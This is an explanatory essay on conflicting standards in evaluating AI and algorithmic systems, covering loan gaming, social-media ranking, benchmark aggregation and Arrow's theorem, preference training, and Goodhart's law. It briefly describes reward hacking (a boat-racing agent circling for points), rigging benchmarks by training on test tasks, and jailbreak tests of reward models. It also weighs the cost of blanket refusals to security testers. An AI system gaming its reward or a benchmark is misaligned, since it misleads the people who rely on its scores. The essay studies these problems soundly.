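A lender wants to tell good risks from bad ones, while an applicant wants to get the loan with as little trouble as possible. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) studies what happens when applicants can change how they look on paper. It proves that if a lender becomes more accurate by guarding against such changes, creditworthy applicants have a harder time getting the loan.

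In the model, the lender publishes its rule, and each applicant has some probability of repaying. If nobody gamed the rule, the lender would be most accurate by accepting everyone with a probability of at least 0.5. But applicants can improve their records without becoming more likely to repay, for example by opening a certain number of credit lines. They will do so if it costs less than the loan is worth to them. The lender can respond by raising its threshold.

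Suppose a loan is worth 1 unit to an applicant, and raising one's apparent repayment probability by 0.1 costs half a unit. Applicants will raise it by up to 0.2 to qualify, so anyone whose true probability is at least 0.3 can meet a threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would again keep out everyone whose true probability is below 0.5. But an applicant with a true probability of 0.6, who used to qualify without doing anything, would now have to spend half a unit to qualify.

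Milli and colleagues define the *social burden* as the average cost of qualifying for people who would repay, including those for whom it costs more than the loan is worth. Assuming an even spread of true probabilities from 0 to 1, the example works out as follows:

| Threshold | Lowest true probability accepted | Lender's accuracy | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 71% | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 74% | 0.36 |
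| 0.7 | 0.5 | 75% | 0.57 |

Earlier research had mostly considered the two extremes, where the lender either ignores gaming or maximises its own accuracy. Milli and colleagues recommend taking the burden into account, which would often lead to a threshold in between. In this example, a threshold of 0.6 gives the lender three of the four extra points of accuracy and adds less than half of the extra burden.

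The burden can also fall unevenly. If the same improvement on paper costs one group twice as much as another, its burden is twice as large at every threshold. If the other group's burden is the one shown in the table, the gap between them grows from 0.21 to 0.57 as the threshold rises. Even if costs are equal, groups can start from different positions. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Raising the threshold therefore adds more to the burden on Black borrowers.

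These results assume that applicants only game the rule. If a higher threshold led them to pay off debts and become more reliable borrowers, the effort might be worth it. The model also leaves out the possibility that a lender with fewer defaults would charge lower interest.

### What keeps people on Twitter

ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) explains that social media platforms earn most of their revenue from advertising, so they have an interest in keeping people on the site. *Engagement-based ranking* orders posts by how likely a user is to respond to or linger over them. In Twitter's own experiments, users spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with a feed that showed the latest posts first.

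In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) examined whether users preferred the tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for them. They recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all these tweets in random order.

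The researchers reported the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers ordinarily vary. Tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24), and they made readers feel worse about that side (0.17). Users were slightly more likely to say they wanted to see the algorithm's tweets overall (0.06), but less likely to say so about its political tweets (0.18).

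Engagement-based ranking is clearly better when judged by time spent, but only slightly better when judged by what users say they want, and for political tweets users say it is worse. If someone stares at an infuriating tweet for two minutes and then wishes they hadn't seen it, the platform has still gained two minutes of their time. But how people spend their time is also evidence of what they want, and it isn't obvious that their survey answers should always take priority.

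The researchers also tried ranking each user's roughly twenty tweets by what the user had said about them. The top ten contained less anger and hostility, but mostly because they included fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. So a feed that suits each reader better may do little for the people the reader's side attacks.

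The audit covered only about two weeks, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. It also measured reactions to individual tweets. A study of Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of their ranking algorithms on users' political hostility over a period of up to three months.

### The other people behind a recommendation

Recommendations affect many people besides those who receive them. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, call for *multistakeholder evaluation*, which assesses the quality of recommendations for several groups. In their example of a hypothetical music streaming service, listeners want to enjoy the music, artists want income and recognition, and the service wants revenue and loyal customers. Songwriters earn royalties from songs that others perform, and concert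 venues sell more tickets when a local act becomes popular. Each group needs different measures, such as ratings for listeners and exposure for artists.

A music streaming service might earn more by favouring popular artists, at the expense of lesser-known artists trying to build an audience. Suppose a playlist has 30 places, and an update cuts the number for lesser-known artists from ten to five. Listeners may rate the playlist just as highly, in which case a listener survey wouldn't detect the artists' loss.

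Most research evaluates recommender systems only from the point of view of the people who receive recommendations. Burke and colleagues note that the usual datasets contain little information about anyone else, so researchers would have to collect it. Publishing the measures could also lead artists and labels to misrepresent their music to score well, much as loan applicants open credit lines they don't need.

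Smith (2025), in *Measuring the Immeasurable*, drew on five studies with more than 100 users, content providers, practitioners and experts to examine how companies can put fairness into practice. She warns that optimising for one definition of fairness may benefit some people and harm others. She argues that practitioners often have to settle for a satisfactory but imperfect evaluation because they have limited time and information. Such an evaluation can at least show that the lesser-known artists lost five places, but someone still has to decide who gets the limited places.

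### Winning at someone else's expense

Some systems succeed by making someone else do worse. Suppose a seller would accept $8,000 for a used car and a buyer would pay up to $10,000. The buyer's old bargaining program would get the car for $9,000, and a new version gets it for $8,700. The buyer gains the $300 that the seller loses. If the seller then gets the new version too, the price may return to $9,000, and both will be back where they started, minus what they paid for the upgrade.

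Better pricing systems can hurt some customers and help others. If a shop learns that a customer would pay $50 for a product, it could raise her price from $40 to $48 and take $8 that she would otherwise have kept. It could also offer the product for $34 to someone who would pay at most $35 and previously didn't buy it. If the product costs $30 to make, the shop and the second customer both gain from the sale.

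Persuasion can also benefit the person being persuaded. A system that persuades a smoker to quit has probably helped him, but the same skill could persuade him to buy a worthless supplement. A test that counts only how many people change their minds would score both the same. A higher score is therefore good for whoever chooses the message but may be good or bad for the person who receives it.

A model that finds software flaws more reliably helps a hospital's security team repair its systems, but it also helps criminals break into them. Who gains more depends partly on who finds a flaw first and how quickly the hospital can fix it.

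Developers can limit this kind of help, for instance by training a model to explain a known flaw but refuse to write a program that exploits it. This protects the public from attackers who couldn't write the program themselves. But it also makes the model less useful to defenders, whose requests can look just like a criminal's. For example, testers a company hires to break into its own systems may need a working attack to show that a flaw is serious.

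Suppose 990 of 1,000 such requests come from legitimate testers and 10 from criminals. Refusing them all is worthwhile only if stopping one criminal matters more than helping 99 testers. If half of the criminals can get the same help elsewhere, stopping one has to matter more than helping 198 testers. A developer can reduce the harm to testers by checking who they are and giving them fuller access, but this may favour large firms over independent researchers, who have no employer to vouch for them.

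### How 837 people compared hiring models

*Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (Yokota and Nakao, 2025), an online study of 837 people in the United States, found little sign that people's standards followed from their position. A developer may therefore not be able to learn what each side wants by asking a few employers and a few employees.

The participants compared hypothetical models that predicted which job applicants an employer would hire. Each comparison showed ten applicants, with their race, their level of expertise, whether the employer had hired them, and two models' predictions, which differed for only two applicants. Each participant made twenty comparisons, choosing the model they thought was better each time. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight the participant gave to each of seven metrics.

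The researchers measured performance by accuracy, precision, sensitivity and specificity. *Specificity* here is the share of unsuccessful applicants whose rejection the model correctly predicted. Three more metrics measured fairness. *Disparate impact* compares how often the model predicts success for Black and white applicants. *Equal opportunity* makes the same comparison among applicants whom the employer hired. The third metric, which the researchers called *counterfactual fairness*, gives a model a higher score for predicting success for highly skilled applicants.

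The researchers then sorted the participants into five clusters with similar preferences:

| Cluster | People | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| A | 377 | Favoured specificity over precision, with no clear preference on fairness |
| B | 368 | Favoured precision over specificity, with no clear preference on fairness |
| C | 41 | Favoured equal opportunity and counterfactual fairness over disparate impact |
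| D | 29 | Gave low priority to equal opportunity and counterfactual fairness |
| E | 22 | Favoured disparate impact and specificity over equal opportunity |

Employers made up 55% of cluster A and 51% of cluster B, compared with 53% of all participants, so being an employer barely helped predict which of the two large clusters someone belonged to. Employees were overrepresented in cluster E, at 64%, but that was only 14 people.

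Some of the difference between A and B could be chance, because twenty choices are few for estimating seven weights, especially when the metrics overlap. The participants were also unusual, since 89% were white and about 95% had experience developing machine learning models. None of them stood to gain or lose a job from their choices, so employers and employees may have answered more alike than they would in a real case.

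Even so, the study shows how an average can hide a disagreement. Clusters A and B contain 89% of the participants, so a developer who averaged everyone's preferences might conclude that people don't care about fairness metrics. The other 92 people mostly had strong views about these metrics and disagreed about which ones mattered.

### When a better design serves both sides

A conflict between two parties is unavoidable only if no available version of the system would make at least one of them better off and neither worse off. Nobody has measured how often no such version exists. Developers can easily miss one if they train only a single model. Fazelpour points out that there are often many models with nearly the same accuracy, which can differ substantially in fairness.

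Better predictions can also help both sides. If the risk tool in the earlier example had a precision of 90% and a miss rate of 10%, its false positive rate would fall from 41.6% to 10.4% in one group and from 25.6% to 6.4% in the other. The rates would still be unequal, but far fewer people who don't reoffend would get a high-risk label in either group, and judges could rely on the label more.

A small loss to one party sometimes removes most of a problem for another. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) reports a test in which making the same change to their records was twice as burdensome for Black individuals as for white individuals. A classifier designed to equalise the two groups' burdens nearly closed the gap, with an accuracy of 82% instead of 84%. But the gap could have closed because one group's burden fell or because the other's rose, so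 we would also need to know which happened.

Social media feeds may have room for improvement too. In the Twitter audit, Milli and colleagues tried a feed that still ranked tweets by users' stated preferences but broke ties in favour of less hostile ones. It greatly reduced hostility towards the other political side without showing users more content from their own. In a later experiment, users whose feed gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform about as much (Northwestern University, 2026). A platform would also want to know the effect on its advertising revenue.

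In a used-car sale, no change to the bargaining program can get both sides a better price, because every dollar the buyer saves is a dollar the seller doesn't receive. But a program could help them both by finding something else to trade. If the seller needs the car for another week and the buyer is in no hurry, they could agree on a later delivery date and a slightly lower price.

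## Combining several standards into one ranking

When an update helps one party and hurts another, the developer still has to decide whether to release it. Many developers compare both versions by several standards and combine the resulting scores or rankings into one ranking. The method for combining them is called an *aggregation rule*, and two sensible rules can put the same two models in opposite orders.

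### Averages that disagree

Suppose model A scores 90 on a programming test and 50 on a medical test, while model B scores 80 and 58.

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 70 | 69 |
| Geometric mean | 67.1 | 68.1 |
| Lower of the two scores | 50 | 58 |
| Arithmetic mean, corrected for guessing | 61.7 | 62.0 |

Ranking by the arithmetic mean depends on the differences between scores. A leads B by 10 points in programming and trails by 8 in medicine, so A ranks higher. Ranking by the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two scores, depends on their ratios. A's programming score is 12.5% higher than B's, but B's medical score is 16% higher than A's, so B ranks higher.

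The last row assumes that the medical test has four possible answers to each question, so a model that guesses scores 25. To correct for this, the developer stretches the medical scale so that 25 becomes 0 and 100 stays at 100. A's 50 becomes 33.3 and B's 58 becomes 44. The correction adds no information about either model, but it makes each medical point count for a third more, which is enough to reverse the order.

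An arithmetic mean of test scores assumes that a point on one test is worth the same as a point on another. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, add that points may be easier to gain on some tasks than on others, in which case an average rewards progress on the easy ones. They call a benchmark *cardinal* if it combines scores and *ordinal* if it uses only the models' rank order on each task, which requires no assumption about what a point is worth.

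### Majorities that go round in a circle

The obvious ordinal rule is majority voting, with each task as a voter. One model beats another if it does better on more tasks. Suppose three tasks rank three models like this:

| | Programming | Medicine | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | X | Y | Z |
| Middle | Y | Z | X |
| Worst | Z | X | Y |

Comparing systems by which one wins on most tasks can fail to produce an overall ranking, even when the systems can be ranked on each task. Suppose system X beats Y on programming and translation, Y beats Z on programming and medicine, and Z beats X on medicine and translation. Each system then loses to another on two of the three tasks, so none can be ranked first. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem for elections in 1785.

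Such cycles also occur in real results. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treats the metrics in HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, as the voters. On questions about formal logic, GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5 and gave shorter answers. Qwen1.5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 and faster. GPT-3.5 was faster than GPT-4 and gave shorter answers. The researchers searched trios of accuracy and efficiency metrics and found such cycles in 51 of 57 subjects.

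The *Borda count* avoids cycles by adding up points. On each task, a model gets one point for every model it beats. If there are no ties, this produces the same order as the *mean win rate*, which many benchmarks use. But a model's points depend on which other models are in the comparison.

Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks, in which a model earns one point for each model it beats on each task. Four tasks rank the models 1, 2, 3 from best to worst, three rank them 2, 3, 1, and two rank them 3, 1, 2. Models 1 and 2 tie with 10 points each. Then someone adds a fourth model, which does worse than model 2 on every task but better than model 1 on three. Model 2 now has 19 points and model 1 has 16, although neither has changed and model 1 still does better than model 2 on six of the nine tasks.

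On HELM's world history questions, adding an old Llama-2 model to a list of 15 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude dropped a place on speed and GPT-3.5 did not. *Beyond Arrow* reports reversals like this in 44 of the 57 subjects.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no ordinal rule can avoid all such problems. His theorem concerns voters and candidates, and Zhang and Hardt restate it with tasks as the voters and models as the candidates. It has five conditions:

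| Condition | In an election | On a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule accepts any combination of voters' rankings | The rule works whatever order each task puts the models in |
| Social ordering | The result is one ranking of all the candidates, with no cycles | The leaderboard places every model, and never has X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X |
| Weak Pareto | If every voter prefers X to Y, X finishes above Y | A model that does better than another on every task finishes above it |
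| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of X and Y depends only on how voters rank those two | Adding or removing a third model can't change which of two models is ahead |
| Non-dictatorship | No one voter always gets their way | No single task settles every comparison |

With at least three candidates and two or more voters, no rule that uses only rankings meets all five conditions. Majority voting does not always give an ordering, and the Borda count violates independence.

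A special case with three tasks shows why. Suppose the rule treats all tasks alike and all models alike. By independence, how it ranks two models then depends only on how many tasks each model does better on. When one model does better on two tasks and the other on one, the rule must always rank the first model higher, always rank the second higher, or always declare a tie. Every pair in the cycle above splits two to one, so the first option produces that cycle and the second produces it in reverse.

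The remaining possibility is that a two-to-one split produces a tie. Suppose the three tasks rank the models Y-X-Z, X-Z-Y and X-Y-Z. X and Y split the tasks two to one, and so do Y and Z, so X ties with Y and Y ties with Z. X must then tie with Z. But all three tasks put X above Z, so the Pareto condition requires X to finish higher. Arrow's full proof also covers rules that treat tasks or models unequally, and the only ones that meet the other four conditions let a single task decide.

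### Scientific theories as candidates

Philosophers of science have argued about whether Arrow's theorem applies when the voters are criteria instead of people, and the same question arises for AI benchmarks. Thomas Kuhn argued in 1977 that scientists judge theories by accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that no one correct procedure combines these into a verdict. Two scientists could weigh them differently and both be reasonable. Samir Okasha, in "Theory Choice and Social Choice" (2011), pointed out that Arrow's theorem seems to lead to a much worse conclusion. If the criteria are voters, the theories are candidates and Arrow's conditions are reasonable, then no procedure is acceptable, whereas Kuhn allowed for several.

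Michael Morreau replied in 2015 that the universal domain condition is not reasonable here. A straight line is a simpler hypothesis than a parabola whatever the data are, so a procedure for choosing theories doesn't need to handle a simplicity ranking that puts the parabola first. Once some patterns of rankings can't arise, Arrow's proof no longer works, and there may be many acceptable procedures, as Kuhn thought.

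Morreau's reply applies to some standards for AI systems, such as size, since a model with 70 billion parameters is always larger than one with 7 billion. Accuracy on a task is less predictable, because a leaderboard has to rank models that nobody has built yet. Ruling out some patterns of rankings helps only if they include the patterns that produce cycles, and HELM's results already contain cycles.

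Okasha preferred a solution that the economist Amartya Sen developed in the 1970s. Arrow allowed the rule to use only rankings, which can show that A is better than B at programming and worse at medicine, but not that the gaps are 10 points and 8. Sen showed that the impossibility disappears if the rule can use richer information. Scores are enough only if they are comparable, so that it makes sense to say that a gain on one scale is larger than a loss on another.

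Statistical model selection, which Okasha discussed, has comparisons of this kind. The Akaike information criterion, for instance, chooses the hypothesis with the lowest value of

2*k* − 2 ln *L*,

where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters and *L* is the probability the fitted hypothesis gives to the data. An extra parameter is worth having only if it raises ln *L* by more than 1. Statisticians didn't pick this exchange rate between simplicity and fit by taste. They derived it, under certain assumptions, from the aim of predicting new data well.

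The spam filter's *r*, which measures how much worse it is to block a legitimate message than to let spam through, is also an exchange rate. Given *r*, the provider can rank any number of filters coherently, because Arrow's theorem applies only when rankings are all there is to combine. Sen's remedy therefore makes a combined ranking possible, but the provider still has to choose *r*, which is difficult because no fact about prediction determines it.

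### How badly do real benchmarks behave?

By Arrow's theorem, any ordinal rule will fail on some pattern of results, but the theorem doesn't establish how often such patterns occur. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to find out. It applied eight voting rules to leaderboards that normally rank systems by average score. On the language benchmark GLUE, human performance came 15th of 30 entries by average score, but second under a rule that counts only the tasks on which an entry finishes first. The number of systems ranked above people therefore depended heavily on the rule.

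On the harder SuperGLUE, no entry beat every other entry on a majority of equally weighted tasks. Rofin and colleagues then found that ten of the 22 entries could each at least match every rival under some set of weights. The other twelve couldn't under any weights, so a buyer can drop them without deciding which tasks matter most.

Zhang and Hardt studied seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks. They measured each benchmark's *diversity*, meaning how much its tasks disagree about the order of the models, and its *sensitivity*, meaning how far the overall ranking can move after a change that ought not to matter. For a cardinal benchmark, such a change might be assigning random answers to a random share of a task's questions. This brings the models' scores on the task closer together without changing their expected order, so the task influences the average less. For an ordinal benchmark,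 the change might be adding weaker models.

More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. None of the eighteen offered a better trade-off between diversity and stability than a straight line drawn between a benchmark that repeats a single task and one that ranks models at random. The weight given to each task hardly matters when all the tasks agree, but when they disagree the weights decide the order, and anything that shifts the weights can shift the ranking. A benchmark on which one general factor explains most of the variation will therefore have a stable ranking, but only because its tasks add little to one another. Zhang and Hardt looked for the largest change they could cause, so accidental changes would usually have a smaller effect.

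*Beyond Arrow* reaches a more optimistic conclusion by an argument similar to Morreau's. A set of rankings is *single-peaked* if someone can line the models up so that each metric ranks models lower the further they are, in either direction, from one point on the line. Rankings from metrics that trade accuracy against speed might be single-peaked along a line from small models to large ones. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting can't produce cycles when the rankings are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd.

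With three models, the test is whether at least one of them never comes last. The cycle above fails because each model comes last once. On HELM's questions about human ageing, GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4 each came first on one metric, but the older GPT-4 never came last. It could therefore be placed in the middle of the line, and it beat each of the others on two of the three metrics.

The researchers tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. In 1,426 of them (41%), the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. Majority voting often produces a coherent ranking even without this condition. Across individual subjects, it did so in 94% of cases, compared with 67% when the rankings were random.

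Some of this success comes from the choice of models and metrics. Most of the combinations had only three to five models, and four of the six metrics were slightly different measures of accuracy, which can be expected to agree. With two accuracy metrics and one efficiency metric, majority voting was coherent 99.9% of the time, probably because the two accuracy metrics usually outvoted the third. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, it was coherent 81% of the time. A coherent ranking may therefore mean that one standard has the most votes, which is close to what Arrow's non-dictatorship condition was meant to exclude.

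### How many tasks would a developer have to train on?

The aggregation rule also affects how easily a developer can push a model to the top by training it on the benchmark's own tasks. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated the smallest number of tasks each model on two benchmarks would need to be trained on to rank first. They assumed that training on a task raises the model's score on that task to 100% and changes nothing else.

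Under the arithmetic mean, a developer's best strategy is to train on the tasks with the most room for improvement. Suppose a model trails the leader by an average of 10 points across 57 tasks, a total of 570 points. If it scores 60 out of 100 on many of them, each of those can add up to 40 points, so perfect scores on 15 are enough to overtake the leader. Under the mean win rate, a perfect score on a task counts no more than narrowly coming first, so the developer has to win on many more tasks.

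| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 | 13 |
| Median | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

These figures are for the median model, which starts well below the top. Strong models need fewer subjects to reach first place. On MMLU, 14% of the models could get there with five subjects or fewer under the arithmetic mean, and 5% could under the mean win rate. Actually training a model on leaked questions would probably raise its scores by less than the calculation assumes, and might lower them on other tasks.

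The mean win rate lets irrelevant models change the order, but it is also the hardest of the four methods to rig for a typical model. HELM's maintainers used it at first because their tests had metrics on different scales. In 2025 they adopted the mean score for a newer leaderboard, partly because the win rate depends on which models are in the comparison. This made the ranking more stable but, on these figures, somewhat easier to game.

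### How preference training combines people

Chatbot developers also combine standards during training, often without choosing a rule. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of replies and say which they prefer. The developer fits a *reward model*, which gives each reply a score, and then trains the chatbot to write replies that score highly. The usual fitting method assumes that people prefer reply *a* to reply *b* with probability

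e<sup>u(a)</sup> / (e<sup>u(a)</sup> + e<sup>u(b)</sup>),

where u(*a*) and u(*b*) are the two scores. This treats disagreement as noise around one shared set of values. But people may disagree because they want different things, and the reward model usually can't see who made each comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information *hidden context*. They proved that, when there is hidden context, the reward model ranks replies by their Borda count, here the average probability that people prefer a reply to one of the alternatives.

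The proof works because fitting stops when the scores predict each reply's actual number of wins, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores from growing without limit. A reply with more actual wins therefore needs a higher score. The result assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the replies, and a reward model that can give each reply any score, so real training will follow it only approximately.

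Suppose a chatbot can answer a request for feedback on a short story with blunt criticism, a mixed review or pure praise. Sixty of 100 people rank blunt criticism first, the mixed review second and pure praise last. The other 40 rank the mixed review first, pure praise second and blunt criticism last.

| Reply | Preferred to the blunt reply | Preferred to the mixed reply | Preferred to praise | Average |
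|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Mixed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Praise | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model scores the mixed reply highest, although 60 people rank it second, behind the blunt one. If the developer had left out the reply that was pure praise, the blunt one would have won by 60 to 40. Including praise changed the winner even though nobody ranked it first, just as adding a weak model to a leaderboard can change the order of the others.

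The mixed reply may still be the right choice. If the 60 people only slightly prefer the blunt reply and it makes the other 40 give up writing, most of us would choose the mixed one. If the 60 learn nothing from a mixed review and the 40 would recover from a blunt one, we probably wouldn't. The comparisons are identical in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses only comparisons can always identify the option with the highest average value, which is also Sen's point about rankings.

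Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80 of 100 users each lose 1 unit of value from the information and the other 20 each gain 20 units. Including the information gives a net gain of 320 units, but 80% of the feedback is against it, so training removes it.

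People can also exploit the rule if they know about it. If the 60 fans of blunt criticism pretended to prefer praise to a mixed review, their first choice would win with an average of 60%, against 50% for praise and 40% for mixed.

The standards being combined can also come from different instructions to the people comparing replies. In one public dataset, people chose the more helpful reply in some comparisons and the less harmful reply in others. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on *jailbreaks*, requests designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness data and 25% for one trained on both.

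They then trained a reward model to estimate a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. A reply that is good by one standard and terrible by the other gets a wide range. When they ranked replies by the bottom of the range, the rate fell to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Ranking by the bottom of the range is also an aggregation rule, and it gives something close to a veto to whichever standard scores a reply lowest.

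### Weighting test questions by a stated value

A developer who must use weights can at least derive them from a stated aim. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) does this for benchmark questions, which most benchmarks weight equally. It uses a *principal–agent model*, in which one party sets incentives and another responds to them. A benchmark designer chooses the weights, and a lab then invests in whatever raises its score.

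In the simplest case there is one question, with weight *v*. The lab invests more if the weight is higher, so its performance rises by *xv*, where *x* measures how cheaply it can improve. Its effort costs *xv*²/2. The result of training is also uncertain, with variance *s*, and a lab with an aversion to risk of *r* bears a further cost of *rsv*²/2. (This *r* has nothing to do with the spam filter's.) If society values each unit of improvement at *w*, the net benefit is

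*wxv* − *xv*²/2 − *rsv*²/2,

which is highest when

*v* = *xw*/(*x* + *rs*).

Suppose two questions are equally valuable, with *w* = 1, and *r* is also 1. If the first is easy to improve on and has reliable results, with *x* = 4 and *s* = 1, its weight should be 0.8. If the second has *x* = 1 and *s* = 4, its weight should be 0.2.

To estimate *w*, Haupt and colleagues used a survey of 1,500 workers about which of their tasks they wanted AI to automate and where they wanted to stay involved. The researchers used a language model to link each test question to the kinds of work it drew on, and checked the model against human judgments. Only 6% of these links, by weight, were to activities where workers welcomed AI both as a replacement and as a helper. Each of the 52 maths questions in the comparison scored worse than at least one general-knowledge question on both measures of what workers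 wanted.

Maths questions may still be worth including, because better maths could help workers indirectly, through science and engineering. The researchers acknowledge that their measure leaves out consumers, students, scientific users and safety. They also estimated costs and noise on models far smaller than today's leading ones, and didn't calculate a final set of weights. But because their value judgment is explicit, someone who cares more about patients or consumers can replace it and repeat the analysis.

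The formula's weights are also meant to lead labs to invest well. A hospital choosing between two finished models has no reason to give a question on drug doses less weight because labs find it expensive to improve on.

### Leaving some pairs unranked

Sometimes the people concerned can narrow down the weights without agreeing on exact values. Sen argued that they can still rank any two options that every remaining weighting puts in the same order, and leave other pairs unranked. The result is a *partial ordering*. His example was Nero, who is supposed to have enjoyed himself while Rome burned. We can know that the Romans lost more than he gained without knowing exactly how to weigh one person's pleasure against another's suffering.

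In the first example of this section, model A is better than model B if programming gets more than 4/9 of the weight. If everyone gives programming between 50% and 80% of the weight, they can agree that A is better, but if some people give it 30%, A and B stay unranked.

Rodemann and Blocher (2024), in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, apply a strict version of this idea to *optimizers*, the procedures that adjust a model's settings during training. They compared three optimizers on eight training problems by speed and by the quality of the result, and ranked one above another only if it was a Pareto improvement over the other. They kept the eight partial orderings separate and looked for typical and unusual ones. On the most unusual problem, training a model on the text of *War and Peace*, the simplest optimizer outperformed the two meant to improve on it, a result that a single average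 would have hidden.

A partial ordering may leave many pairs of models unranked. If two models are equally likely to win on each criterion and the criteria are unrelated, one model wins on both of two criteria half the time, but on all of ten criteria only once in 512. Real benchmarks are correlated, so usually fewer pairs are left unranked. *Beyond Arrow* recommends a compromise for majority voting when there is no overall winner. The designer reports the smallest group of models that all beat every model outside it, and the buyer chooses from that group by whatever matters most to them.

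The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that two models can remain unranked without being equally good. Suppose someone thinks that neither A nor B is better overall. If the two were exactly equal, raising B's medical score from 58 to 59 would make B better than A. But the person may reasonably still think that neither is better, in which case the two weren't equal before.

Chang rejects the explanation that such options can't be compared at all. She asks us to compare Mozart's creativity with Michelangelo's. Mozart was clearly more creative than a talentless sculptor. Now imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly more creative than the last, ending with Michelangelo. Chang finds it implausible that one small improvement could turn a pair we can compare into a pair we can't. She concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, although neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls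 this fourth relation being *on a par*.

John Broome argues instead that "better" is vague. There may be no fact about exactly where the sculptors stop being worse than Mozart, just as there is no exact number of grains at which sand becomes a heap. His account also weakens Chang's argument from small steps, because we can cross a vague boundary in small steps without being able to say when. It isn't obvious whether Chang or Broome is right, but on both accounts a developer can't treat A and B as a tie that the smallest advantage would break.

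A series of updates can leave users with a model that is worse on every standard, even if no single update is worse overall than the model it replaces. Suppose a developer replaces A, which scores 90 in programming and 50 in medicine, with B, which scores 80 and 58, because B is not worse overall. Later the developer replaces B with C, which scores 88 and 49, for the same reason. C is worse than A at both programming and medicine. The developer would have noticed this by comparing C with A as well as with B.

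## Proxy objectives: when a better score is a worse result

Even when everyone agrees on the tests and their weights, the tests are usually proxies for the target, so a new version can score better while giving people less of what they want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, mention a program that played a boat-racing game for points and spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

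A higher proxy score guarantees that a system is no worse on the target only if, among the versions training could produce, the proxy never scores a worse version above a better one. This condition is much stronger than correlation. A proxy might rank 999 of every 1,000 pairs correctly, but training searches for high scores and may find a version that the proxy ranks wrongly.

### Goodhart's law

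In 1975, while discussing monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns usually break down when someone relies on them "for control purposes", as *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes him. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularized it. The usual version is now "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Here "target" means a number that people try to raise, not what they ultimately want.

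David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways a better score can be a worse result, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises them. Suppose a developer scores a chatbot's answers by length, because longer answers were usually better in the past.

- *Regressional*: length and quality are only loosely related, so the longest of 100 answers is probably better than average but probably not the best.
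- *Extremal*: the relationship holds only within the range people have observed. If past answers had 50 to 400 words, they are no guide to answers of 3,000 words.
- *Causal*: answers tend to be long because they are informative. Padding an answer makes it longer without making it more informative.
- *Adversarial*: someone who knows the rule exploits it. A contractor who gets paid by the score can pad answers on purpose, much as some universities have rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective in rankings.

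Regressional effects alone may never make a better score a worse result. Suppose the proxy is the target plus random noise, and both follow a normal distribution. For each extra point on the proxy, the target then rises on average by

Var(target) / (Var(target) + Var(noise)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average 2 points better. The score overstates the gain, but a developer who knows the two variances can correct for that. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* doubts that Goodhart's original law was about this effect at all.

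How the errors are distributed makes a large difference. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also treats a proxy as the goal plus an error, and finds only a very weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, then among the top-scoring options, higher scores go with worse results.

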